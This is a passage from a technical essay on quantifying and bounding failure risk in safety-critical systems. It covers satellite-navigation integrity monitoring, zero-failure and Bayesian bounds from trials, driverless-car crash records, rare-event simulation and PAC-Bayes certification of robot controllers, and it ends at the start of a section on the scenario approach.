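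Wan and colleagues solve this by having the checker work out the whole set of acceptable actions without relying on the proposals. It first calculates a region that very probably contains the true state of the world, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. It then accepts only actions that are safe in every state in that region. Further proposals add no risk, because the set contains no unsafe action unless the calculation has gone wrong.

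Their *risk ledger* uses the union bound to add up three probabilities over a mission:

- the true state lies outside the calculated region at some point;
- the checker accepts an action that isn't safe throughout the region;
- the assumptions made at design time fail, for example because the fallback is not as safe as its designers believed.

State estimation and action selection therefore have separate entries. The entry for action selection is zero if the checker uses an exact calculation instead of random sampling. The shuttle's daily allowance of 10 in a million might then be 8 in a million for state estimation plus 2 in a million for design assumptions. The total holds for any controller that can't bypass the checker, so the operator could replace a machine-learning controller without redoing the ledger.

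The entry for state estimation is the hardest to justify. The region has to contain the true values of all the quantities at once, and 13 separate 95% intervals would all contain their true values only 51% of the time if their errors were independent. Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any ledger. If the shuttle's readings are the same for an empty road as for a road with a hidden car, a checker that lets it cross 99% of empty roads also lets it cross 99% of roads with a hidden car. The shuttle has to find a better view or choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as waiting.

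### Requirements for a satellite-guided landing

A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance from each satellite in view and calculates its position from those distances. It can't observe its own position error, so it has to calculate how large the error could be. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), gives the requirements for LPV-200, a landing approach in which satellite navigation can guide an aircraft to as low as 200 feet before the pilot has to see the runway.

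| Term | Meaning | Value for LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | Largest position error allowed without a warning | 35 m vertical, 40 m horizontal |
| Time to alert | Longest allowed delay before the warning | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | Probability that the error exceeds an alert limit without a timely warning | At most 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity | Probability that the service, once available, lasts through the operation | At most 8 interruptions in a million per 15 seconds |
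| Protection level | Limit on the position error, calculated in flight for the allowed integrity risk | Must be below the alert limit |

A protection level limits the size of the error for a fixed probability, whereas a runtime risk bound limits the probability of a fixed harm. One advantage is that the receiver doesn't need to know the alert limit, which varies between operations. An error beyond the alert limit is not yet an accident, so the 2 in 10 million is a limit on the probability of a dangerous condition, not of a crash.

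### From an hourly rate to a multiplier

*The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) explains how aviation authorities divided the risk for receivers that use corrections from a ground network. In cruise, the allowance for this calculation is 5 in 100 million per hour. Errors in the corrections for the upper atmosphere change slowly, so the authorities assumed one independent error every 6 minutes, or 10 per hour, and allowed 5 in a billion for each. For an approach, which takes about 150 seconds, they assumed a single independent error. They allowed 1 in 10 million for vertical errors and only 1 in a billion for horizontal ones, because horizontal positions are more accurate and the horizontal limit leaves more room.

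If the vertical error follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the probability that it exceeds 5.33 standard deviations, up or down, is 1 in 10 million. When no satellite is faulty, the vertical protection level is therefore 5.33 times the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 4 m gives a protection level of 21.3 m, which is below the 35 m limit, so the approach may proceed. A standard deviation of 7 m gives 37.3 m, which is above the limit, so the approach may not proceed. The standard deviation depends partly on where the satellites are in the sky, so whether the approach may proceed can change as they move.

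The 4 m and 7 m in this example are deliberately cautious. The reference algorithm published by the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019) adds a separate accuracy test for LPV-200 that uses a less cautious error model. The aircraft passes this test only if the standard deviation is at most 1.87 m.

### Allowing for faulty satellites

Advanced RAIM lets a receiver check for faults by comparing satellites with one another. Its reference method, *solution separation*, works as follows:

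1. The receiver lists the possible faults and their probabilities. Typical values are 1 in 100,000 per approach for a fault in one satellite and 1 in 10,000 for a fault affecting a whole constellation, such as GPS or Galileo. It also lists combinations of faults until those left out have a negligible total probability, which it subtracts from the allowed risk.
2. It calculates a position from all the satellites, then a *subset solution* for each listed fault, leaving out the satellites that the fault would affect.
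3. It compares each subset solution with the full one. If they differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alert or tries to exclude the faulty satellites.
4. If every comparison passes, it calculates the protection level by adding up the remaining risk from all the faults.

The last step uses a geometric argument. If a satellite is faulty but the comparison has passed, the full solution is within the threshold *T* of a subset solution that the fault doesn't affect. The full solution can then be wrong by more than the protection level only if the subset solution is wrong by more than the protection level minus *T*. The receiver can calculate how likely that is from the ordinary errors of the remaining satellites, whatever the size of the fault.

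In simplified form, the vertical protection level (VPL) is the value that satisfies

2Q(VPL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((VPL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = allowed risk

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the full solution. For each fault *k*, pₖ is its probability, Tₖ its threshold and σₖ the standard deviation of its subset solution. Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed error exceeds x standard deviations in one direction. Without the sum over faults, an allowed risk of 1 in 10 million gives the same multiplier of 5.33 as before.

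The number of fault combinations grows quickly. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description*, by Blanch, Walter and colleagues, gives an example in which the receiver sees 20 satellites, each with a fault probability of 1 in 10,000. The receiver has to consider 20 single faults and 190 pairs, but it can leave out three or more simultaneous satellite faults because their total probability is below 1.33 in a billion.

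The technical subgroup's worked example has 10 satellites in two constellations and gives a vertical protection level of 18.3 m. Most of the risk comes from faults that affect a whole constellation. For one of the two constellations, the threshold is 7.3 m, the allowance for constant biases is 2.9 m and the standard deviation of the subset solution is 2.46 m. Subtracting the threshold and the bias allowance from the protection level leaves 8.1 m, or 3.3 standard deviations, which a normally distributed error exceeds about once in 2,000 cases. Multiplying by the fault probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a risk of about 5 in 100 million, half of the algorithm's total budget of 1 in 10 million per approach.

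Faults of this kind are the common-cause faults of satellite navigation. If all the satellites in a constellation are wrong in a consistent way, comparing them with one another does not reveal the error. *Advanced RAIM* records two such faults in Russia's GLONASS constellation, one of which followed adjustments to its clock reference. The receiver guards against these faults by excluding the entire constellation and relying on another. Aviation treats a fault common to several constellations as too unlikely to include in the risk calculation.

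The fault probabilities come from outside the receiver. *Advanced RAIM* acknowledges that past service alone can't establish such low values, so the method also depends on published commitments from the satellite operators. If constellation faults were ten times as likely as assumed, their contribution to the risk would be ten times as large, and the receiver could not detect the error.

### Overbounding

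Real errors don't follow a normal distribution exactly, and small differences matter a lot at 5.33 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation were 10% larger than assumed, the error would exceed the protection level about 13 times as often as intended. Engineers therefore use *overbounding*, which replaces the real distribution of each error with a wider normal distribution that gives large errors at least as much probability. They often add an allowance for a constant bias.

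An overbound for each satellite's error doesn't automatically give an overbound for the position error, which combines the errors from all the satellites. Roturier and colleagues report that it does if each real error distribution is symmetric and has a single peak, but nobody could guarantee this for every system. In 2000 the experts advising the International Civil Aviation Organization found no general method and made each system's designer responsible for justifying the method used.

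This danger appeared in a recent road test in Hong Kong, where Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, combined satellite measurements with motion sensors on a car. On a fairly open route, 79% of the horizontal errors exceeded three calculated standard deviations, compared with the 0.27% expected of normally distributed errors. The likely cause was slowly changing errors, such as leftover atmospheric delay, which the calculation treated as new random noise each second. A protection level based only on the calculated standard deviation was too small once in 1,310 readings, by 2 cm, less than the uncertainty in the car's true position. Adding allowances for biases and faults raised the average horizontal protection level by 5.5%, and the level then exceeded the error at every reading.

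### The trade against false alerts

A lower threshold detects smaller faults, which reduces the protection level, but it causes more false alerts, which interrupt approaches and count against continuity. The technical subgroup allows 3.9 false vertical alerts per million approaches and divides this allowance equally among the monitored faults, again using the union bound. In its worked example, this puts each threshold at 5.1 standard deviations of the normal difference between the full and subset solutions.

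Allowing a thousand times as many false alerts would lower the thresholds to about 3.6 standard deviations, but would reduce the vertical protection level only from 18.3 m to roughly 16 m. With a limit of 35 m, the extra alerts would bring no benefit, because 18.3 m is already below the limit. They might be worthwhile for a car with a limit of 2 m, where small reductions matter.

### Cars among buildings

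Cars need tighter limits than aircraft and receive worse signals. In *Tight Position Bounding for Automotive Integrity*, Julien, Bryant and colleagues, most of whom work for the receiver manufacturer u-blox, expect alert limits of 0.5 to 10 m and a time to alert of about one second. They give a target of less than one dangerous position error per 10 million hours of driving. Aircraft receivers typically smooth their measurements over 100 seconds to reduce noise, but a car passing buildings and bridges rarely keeps an unbroken signal for that long.

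*GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026) identifies two dominant sources of error in cities. A receiver may pick up a direct signal mixed with its reflections, or only the reflected signal of a satellite hidden behind a building. Either can affect many satellites at once, which undermines the assumption that satellites fail separately. Julien and colleagues give the example of a car under a fuelling station canopy. When too many signals look inconsistent, their method reports no position, as if the car had entered a tunnel. This avoids relying on a false bound, but it leaves the car without satellite navigation on the most difficult streets.

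Hu and colleagues measured how often this matters. On their second route, through a dense part of Hong Kong, buildings blocked nearly 70% of the sky, and the system could use only about a third of the satellites that would otherwise have been in view. Every valid protection level exceeded the true error, but the horizontal protection level was below a 15 m limit only 20.8% of the time, compared with 87.7% on the more open route.

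It also matters whether risk is limited per calculation or per hour. Hu and colleagues allow a risk of 1 in 10 million for each calculation, and the system makes one every second. Over an hour, that adds up to a limit of 3.6 in 10,000, which is 3,600 times Julien and colleagues' target. Counting only independent errors, as aviation does, would lower the hourly limit, but it would still be at least 25 times the target.

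These drives cannot confirm the limit for a single calculation either. The two routes produced more than 2,500 valid protection levels, but errors persisted from one second to the next. Hu and colleagues therefore estimate that each set of horizontal or vertical results was equivalent to only 9 to 44 independent samples. With no failures in so few samples, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is between 7% and 32%.

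## Bounding a failure rate from trials

The simplest evidence about the shuttle's collision probability is a count of its crossings and collisions. Using this count requires no model of traffic or software, but the trials must resemble real service and be independent of one another. Showing that the risk is small enough for regulators to accept often takes more trials than anyone can run, and researchers have argued since the 1990s about which other evidence can make up for the missing trials.

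### A record without failures

Suppose each crossing independently has a probability *p* of a collision. The chance of *n* clean crossings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. For 99% confidence it becomes the logarithm of 100, or about 4.6.

A bound of 5 in 100 million requires 60 million clean crossings, or 3 million hours of service. A hundred shuttles working ten-hour days would take just over eight years to complete them. With the emergency brake described earlier, which fails once in 100 demands, the controller's own limit is 5 in a million. That requires 600,000 clean crossings, and the same fleet would complete them in a month. The brake also needs about 300 clean trials, in situations where the controller has already made an error.

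A shuttle whose true risk is below the accepted level can still fail this test. If its risk were a tenth of that level, it would have a 26% chance of at least one collision in 60 million crossings. A manufacturer who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a shuttle much safer than the limit requires.

### A record with failures

If the record contains *k* collisions, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer collisions would have a 5% chance:

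Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* crossings out of *n*. The resulting bound is called the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound. For rare events, it is about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. One collision therefore raises the number of crossings the shuttle needs from 60 million to 95 million.

The operator has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at 60 million crossings if there are no collisions, and otherwise to continue to 95 million and allow one collision in total. A shuttle whose collision rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

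*Hoeffding's inequality* is easier to calculate and covers any independent results that lie between 0 and 1, including graded ones such as the share of a route completed safely. If the observed average is p̂, then with confidence 1 − δ the true average is at most

p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For rare failures it is a very poor choice:

| Risk to be shown | Confidence | Clean trials, exact bound | Clean trials, Hoeffding |
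|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in a million | 95% | 600,000 | 60 billion |
| 5 in 100 million | 95% | 60 million | 600 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

An engineer who is only counting failures has no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality. It has to hold even for an outcome that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, where averages fluctuate most. The average of a rare event fluctuates far less, but the formula doesn't account for this. Its margin also shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

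### Why testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the reliability that aircraft and similar systems require. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

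Debugging doesn't reach the target failure rate any faster. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs whose failure rates earlier researchers had recorded after each repair. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

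Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, run once a second and fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli show that testing can't determine whether the failures are independent, because a hundred years of trials would probably reveal no shared failures even if they occurred a thousand times as often as independence implies. Shared failures are frequent enough to count only at lower reliability. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

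Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. An observer who knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t*. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation first. A good development method adds only limited confidence. If a method had succeeded in all of ten earlier projects, and nothing else were known about it, the probability of success in the next would be 11 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini still didn't consider a requirement of one failure per billion hours absurd, because even that rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

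These arguments rule out demonstrating ultra-high reliability, but many useful targets are lower. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, and notes that engineers have tested a nuclear reactor's protection system this way. A large fleet can demonstrate a lower failure probability, as the shuttle's 600,000 crossings show.

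For smaller probabilities, Rushby uses the idea that a simple program might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. The program's probability of failure is then no higher than the probability that it is imperfect. This is particularly useful for a simple monitor that guards a complicated controller, because the controller's failure probability can be multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, without assuming that the two fail independently. If the shuttle's controller fails at 5 crossings in a million and its braking software has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the product is the accepted 5 in 100 million. The product covers only software faults, so a blinded sensor needs separate treatment. Every shuttle would also run the same braking software, so a flaw in it would affect the whole fleet, and the collision rate could be up to 100 times the accepted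 one.

### The assumption of a constant probability

Even a sufficiently long failure-free record proves little if the probability of failure changes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) objects to the whole approach on these grounds. An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, translates failure-free operation into safety levels. The strictest level for continuously operating systems requires 4.6 billion failure-free hours at 99% confidence. RTCA/DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rejects such reliability figures.

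Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. An operator who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and the program would have failed the next day. The zero-failure formula would have given an upper bound of about 1 in 12,000 per hour. They also point out that a million copies running for an hour each are no evidence that one copy can run for two hours, since a counter or memory may take more than an hour to overflow.

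The usual defence of giving software a failure probability is that nobody knows when the conditions that make it fail will arise. This seems right but incomplete. The leap-year program has a valid failure probability for a randomly chosen day, but the tester did not have a random sample of days. The shuttle's operator could easily make the same mistake by running all 60 million crossings in summer, and the 3/n formula would not reveal it. Even with a representative sample, the result is only a marginal guarantee, so it can't serve as the bound for a particular foggy crossing.

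### Starting from partial beliefs

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. If the tests contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify a complete one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only a few defensible statements about the prior, then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer.

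Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to driverless cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the fatality rate per mile is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no rate is physically credible. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after *n* miles without a death, that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit *p*. In the worst prior, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is only just worse than *p*, where it is hardest to detect. The resulting confidence is

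θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A widely cited study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Strigini (2021) calculates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour.

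Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the required mileage to 69 million miles if the assessor was already 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers. If that initial confidence is only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The formula gives RAND's figure when it is about 50%.

The reduction in test miles is less impressive because it comes from the assessor's prior belief. Anyone who is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than people is at least 90% sure that it is as safe as people, so the road test only has to raise 90% to 95%. An assessor who started at 95% would need no miles. The Bayesian 95% is also a degree of belief about this particular car, whereas RAND's 95% is a confidence level. The method is useful because it makes the prior belief explicit and stops the assessor from unknowingly adding favourable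 assumptions. However, it never supports a claim stricter than ε, however many clean miles the car drives.

A single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, given the same 90% belief and a floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The worst prior now gives a car that meets the goal almost no chance of killing anyone, so a death is very strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it. Raising the floor to one death in 10¹² miles would cut the requirement to about 0.9 billion miles. The choice of floor hardly affects the requirement when there are no deaths but affects it a lot after one, so an assessor should be able to defend that choice before the first death occurs.

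### The driverless record to June 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. These figures imply that Waymo had three such crashes and human drivers would have had 58. With three events, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 7.75 divided by 271.3 million miles, or 0.029 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, about seven times that bound, so chance can't explain the difference.

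The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries, so at most three of its crashes were fatal, leaving aside any for which it has not yet obtained a police report. The bound depends on how many:

| Fatal crashes among the three | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no fatal crash, the record would fall just short of RAND's 275 million miles. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total through March at over 220 million miles, so at that pace the fleet would have covered the missing distance in about a week. With one fatal crash, the required distance would rise to 435 million miles. The comparison is rough because RAND's figure is based on deaths rather than fatal crashes and covers all American roads, while Waymo's cars drive on mapped city streets. Waymo advises against using a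 national average.

A record of no serious crashes can be weak evidence of safety when the mileage is low. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction. But the 95% upper bound on its serious crash rate there is 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. Average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering that distance without a serious crash. The evidence from Los Angeles is convincing because Waymo drove 67.1 million miles there without a serious crash, which gives an upper bound of 0.045 against a benchmark of 0.15.

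More frequent events give tighter bounds. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate corresponds to roughly 64 crashes, which puts its upper bound at about 1.6 per million miles. A low overall crash rate makes a low fatal crash rate more plausible but doesn't bound it, because a car that is excellent at avoiding minor crashes could still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

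### Doubt about a claimed probability

Engineers seldom have enough trials for a very small probability, so they support it with design analysis, and the analysis may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk given in June 2025, works through what follows. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but the other 10% are much worse, at 1 in 100. Somebody who boards a new type knowing nothing more accepts a risk of up to

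0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about 1 in 1,000. The percentages are illustrative. As with a statistical bound that may rest on unrepresentative data, the doubt accounts for almost all the risk.

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example with much less doubt. An assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is 1 in a billion, and sure that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The risk is still about 1 in 100,000. Proving 1 in a trillion with the same 99% confidence would leave that figure unchanged. The effort would be better spent on reducing the 1% doubt or on limiting how high the failure probability could be if the claim is wrong.

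Accident-free operation lowers the estimated risk because a very dangerous system would probably have had an accident already. After 1,000 accident-free flights, an accident probability of 1 in 100 per flight is no longer believable, but 1 in 1,000 is. The worst case therefore changes with the evidence, staying near 1/n after *n* accident-free flights. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out to handle this formally. In Strigini's example, the overall risk falls to about 4 in 100,000 after 1,000 accident-free flights and to 1.4 in 10 million after a million. It approaches the claimed value but never falls below it.

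A *backup claim* limits the accident probability even if the main argument is wrong. If the engineers can show that the probability in that case is no worse than 1 in 10,000, the 10% doubt contributes 1 in 100,000, and the total falls by a factor of 100 before the aircraft has flown. Strigini observes that regulators like to see such material, although it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. The benefit fades after about 10,000 accident-free flights, because those flights alone support an equally good limit.

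The same reasoning could reduce the service the shuttle needs. Suppose its operator is 99% confident that the collision probability is at most 1 in 100 million per crossing, and has a backup claim of 1 in 10,000. The initial risk is about 1 in a million, 20 times what the regulator accepts. It would fall to the accepted 5 in 100 million after roughly 93,000 crossings without a collision, which would take 4,600 hours of service instead of 3 million. But the result is an expected risk, not a bound at 95% confidence, and it depends almost entirely on the initial 99%. Bishop and colleagues recommend studying how often past safety claims have been wrong, and how badly, which would provide the evidence needed to justify such a percentage.

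### Simulating rare events

Butler and Finelli identified one exception to their argument. Testing may be feasible if a system receives inputs slowly in use but engineers can test it quickly. The shuttle makes one crossing every three minutes. If one computer could simulate a crossing in a tenth of a second, it could simulate 60 million crossings in 69 days.

Rare-event methods reduce the work further. In *importance sampling*, the engineer simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then corrects for this in the results. If f(x) is the real probability of a situation x and g(x) is its probability in the simulator, each simulated collision counts as f(x)/g(x) of a collision. Suppose serious collisions happen only when a speeding car emerges from behind a parked lorry, which happens at 1 crossing in 100,000. The engineer can then simulate just those crossings. If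 600 of them produce no serious collision, the 95% upper bound on the probability of one is 1 in 200 for such a crossing, and 5 in 100 million over all crossings. Without importance sampling, the same bound would require about 60 million simulated crossings with no serious collision.

*Splitting* suits cases where the engineer doesn't know which situations are dangerous but can tell when one is getting worse. The simulator saves every run in which another vehicle comes within, say, two seconds of the shuttle. It restarts many copies from those points with fresh randomness, saves the ones that come within one second, and continues until some collide. If the stages have probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 40, the estimated collision probability is their product, 5 in 100 million. A few thousand runs per stage are enough to estimate each stage's probability.

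Both methods reduce the computation needed to find out what happens in the simulator. If the speeding car actually appears at 1 crossing in 10,000, the importance-sampling bound is ten times too low. If the simulated camera never goes blind in low sun, no run will include a collision caused by that blindness. The statistical margin can look reassuringly narrow in both cases because it covers only the randomness inside the simulator. Strigini's sum applies here too. A 1% chance that the simulator omits something important, with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 if it does, adds 1 in a million to the shuttle's risk, which is 20 times the accepted figure.

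Simulation therefore needs road data to check how often each situation occurs and whether simulated sensors fail as real ones do. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the road testing needed to support a claim about a vehicle's remaining risk. They found that every method had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

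### After a software update

Manufacturers change their software while they collect the evidence. On a strict reading of the statistics, trials of the old version do not count as evidence for the new one. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change restarts the count, unless somebody can justify using the earlier data. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on how much worse that fault could make the system. If this rule were applied literally, a shuttle fleet that needs eight years of clean service could not install an update for eight years, even to remove a known danger.

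Zhao and colleagues calculate cases between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. Their assessor has the 69 million clean miles that sufficed for the old version, and some confidence that the new version is no worse. If that confidence is 100%, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had a strong belief in the old design but can only compare the new one with it. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car is moved to another city.

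Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles on the old version raise the requirement for the new one. These miles make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and the worst-case prior then puts more weight on the possibility that the update made the system less safe.

Waymo approves software one release at a time, so its 271.3 million miles were driven by a series of different systems. They are good evidence of the fleet's past safety and the company's ability to produce safe releases. To use them as a bound for the version now on the road, an assessor has to say how likely the latest release is to be no worse than its predecessors. A simple braking system that stays the same through every update would make that easier to argue, because it would limit the damage a bad release can do.

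## Bounds from learning theory: PAC-Bayes, scenario and conformal methods

Counting failures gives a valid bound only if engineers settle on a controller before the trials begin. Often they instead run many versions on the same recorded or simulated crossings, adjust the controller until it does well, and then want to use those results as evidence. Statistical learning theory provides bounds that remain valid after this kind of tuning. A related method, conformal prediction, bounds the errors in the predictions a controller relies on.

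### The cost of picking the best

Suppose a controller's collision probability is just above 1 in 1,000. It has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 simulated crossings without a collision, and the 3/n formula would then give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, which is too low. A 95% confidence level allows for this 5% chance of error. But if an engineer tests 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one finishes without a collision is 64%. An engineer who keeps a collision-free controller and reports its bound with 95% confidence would therefore report a wrong bound almost two times in three.

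*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) proves that if each of *m* candidates has a bound with confidence 1 − δ, the confidence in the lowest of those bounds can fall to (1 − δ)ᵐ. To keep the final confidence at 1 − δ, the engineer computes each bound at the higher confidence of (1 − δ)^(1/m). For 20 candidates and a final confidence of 95%, that is 99.74% each, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 6/n, so every candidate needs twice as many clean crossings to get the same bound. For 1,000 candidates the bound becomes 9.9/n. An engineer with enough crossings can instead choose a controller on one batch and compute its bound on a fresh one, which needs no correction.

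Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each of 20 plans 30 times and chose the one with the lowest bound on its cost. Over 500 repetitions of this test, the corrected bound held at least 80% of the time, as intended, but the uncorrected one did not. They point out that Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, omit this correction when using sampled risk bounds to select the least risky of several controllers.

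### PAC-Bayes bounds

A neural network has too many possible settings to list and test one by one. *PAC-Bayes* theory, whose first three letters stand for "probably approximately correct", instead measures how far the tuning has moved the controller from a starting guess. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply it to robots. The designer first chooses a *prior* P₀, a probability distribution over controllers, without looking at the data. After seeing how controllers perform in *N* sample environments, the designer chooses a second distribution P, the *posterior*, by any method at all. The robot then draws its controller at random from P. With confidence 1 − δ,

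kl(Ĉ ‖ C) ≤ [KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N

The terms are:

- C is the true failure rate, averaged over new environments and over controllers drawn from P. This is the unknown quantity.
- Ĉ is the same average over the *N* sample environments.
- kl(Ĉ ‖ C) measures how far apart the two rates are. It equals Ĉ ln(Ĉ/C) + (1 − Ĉ) ln((1 − Ĉ)/(1 − C)), which is zero when they match. The upper bound is the largest C that satisfies the inequality.
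- KL(P ‖ P₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P/P₀) over controllers drawn from P. It is zero if the designer left the prior unchanged, and it grows as P concentrates on controllers that the prior considered unlikely.
- δ is the permitted chance that the sample environments were unrepresentative and the bound is wrong.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" are a little misleading. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that they mean only that the prior is independent of the data and the posterior may depend on it. A bad prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

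If the prior gives equal weight to *L* controllers and the designer chooses one, the divergence is ln *L*, which is 3.9 for 50 controllers and 13.8 for a million. To show that the shuttle's risk is at most 5 in 100 million at 95% confidence, the formula requires about 270 million collision-free crossings if there was only one candidate controller, and about 550 million if the designer picked the best of a million. Choosing among a million controllers therefore only about doubles the requirement, but even with one candidate the formula requires more than four times the 60 million crossings of the simple bound.

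Majumdar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated ground vehicle that drives at 2.5 metres per second through a field of 20 to 40 pillars. A failure was a collision within five seconds. They started from an equal weighting of 50 steering rules, computed the bound at 99% confidence, and estimated the true failure rate in 100,000 new environments:

| Sample environments | Certified failure rate | Estimated true failure rate |
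|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

They also certified a small drone in simulation, bounding its failure rate at 11.4%. When they then flew it among real obstacles, it failed in 2 of 20 flights. Twenty flights are too few to confirm the bound, since two failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. A motion-capture system supplied the drone with simulated distance readings, so the flights did not test a real sensor.

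The bound was looser for a neural network that guided a simulated robot arm to grasp objects. The certified failure rate was 29.4%, but the arm failed on only 18% of 1,000 new objects. The theory still helped with training. Majumdar and colleagues trained the network to minimise an upper limit that includes the divergence, and the same network trained without that term failed on 22%. According to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), robotics researchers increasingly use PAC-Bayes bounds both to certify controllers and to train them.

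A better prior makes the bound tighter. The designer can use part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound, though this leaves fewer cases for computing the bound. Tasdighi and colleagues split the data several times and used each part to provide the prior for the next. On simulated locomotion tasks, the bounds became significantly tighter as they added splits.

The designer fixes the prior, the posterior and the bound before deployment. In operation, the robot only draws a controller from the posterior and runs it, so the bound does not change with current conditions such as fog. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it applies to the average over environments like those in the sample.

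### The scenario approach

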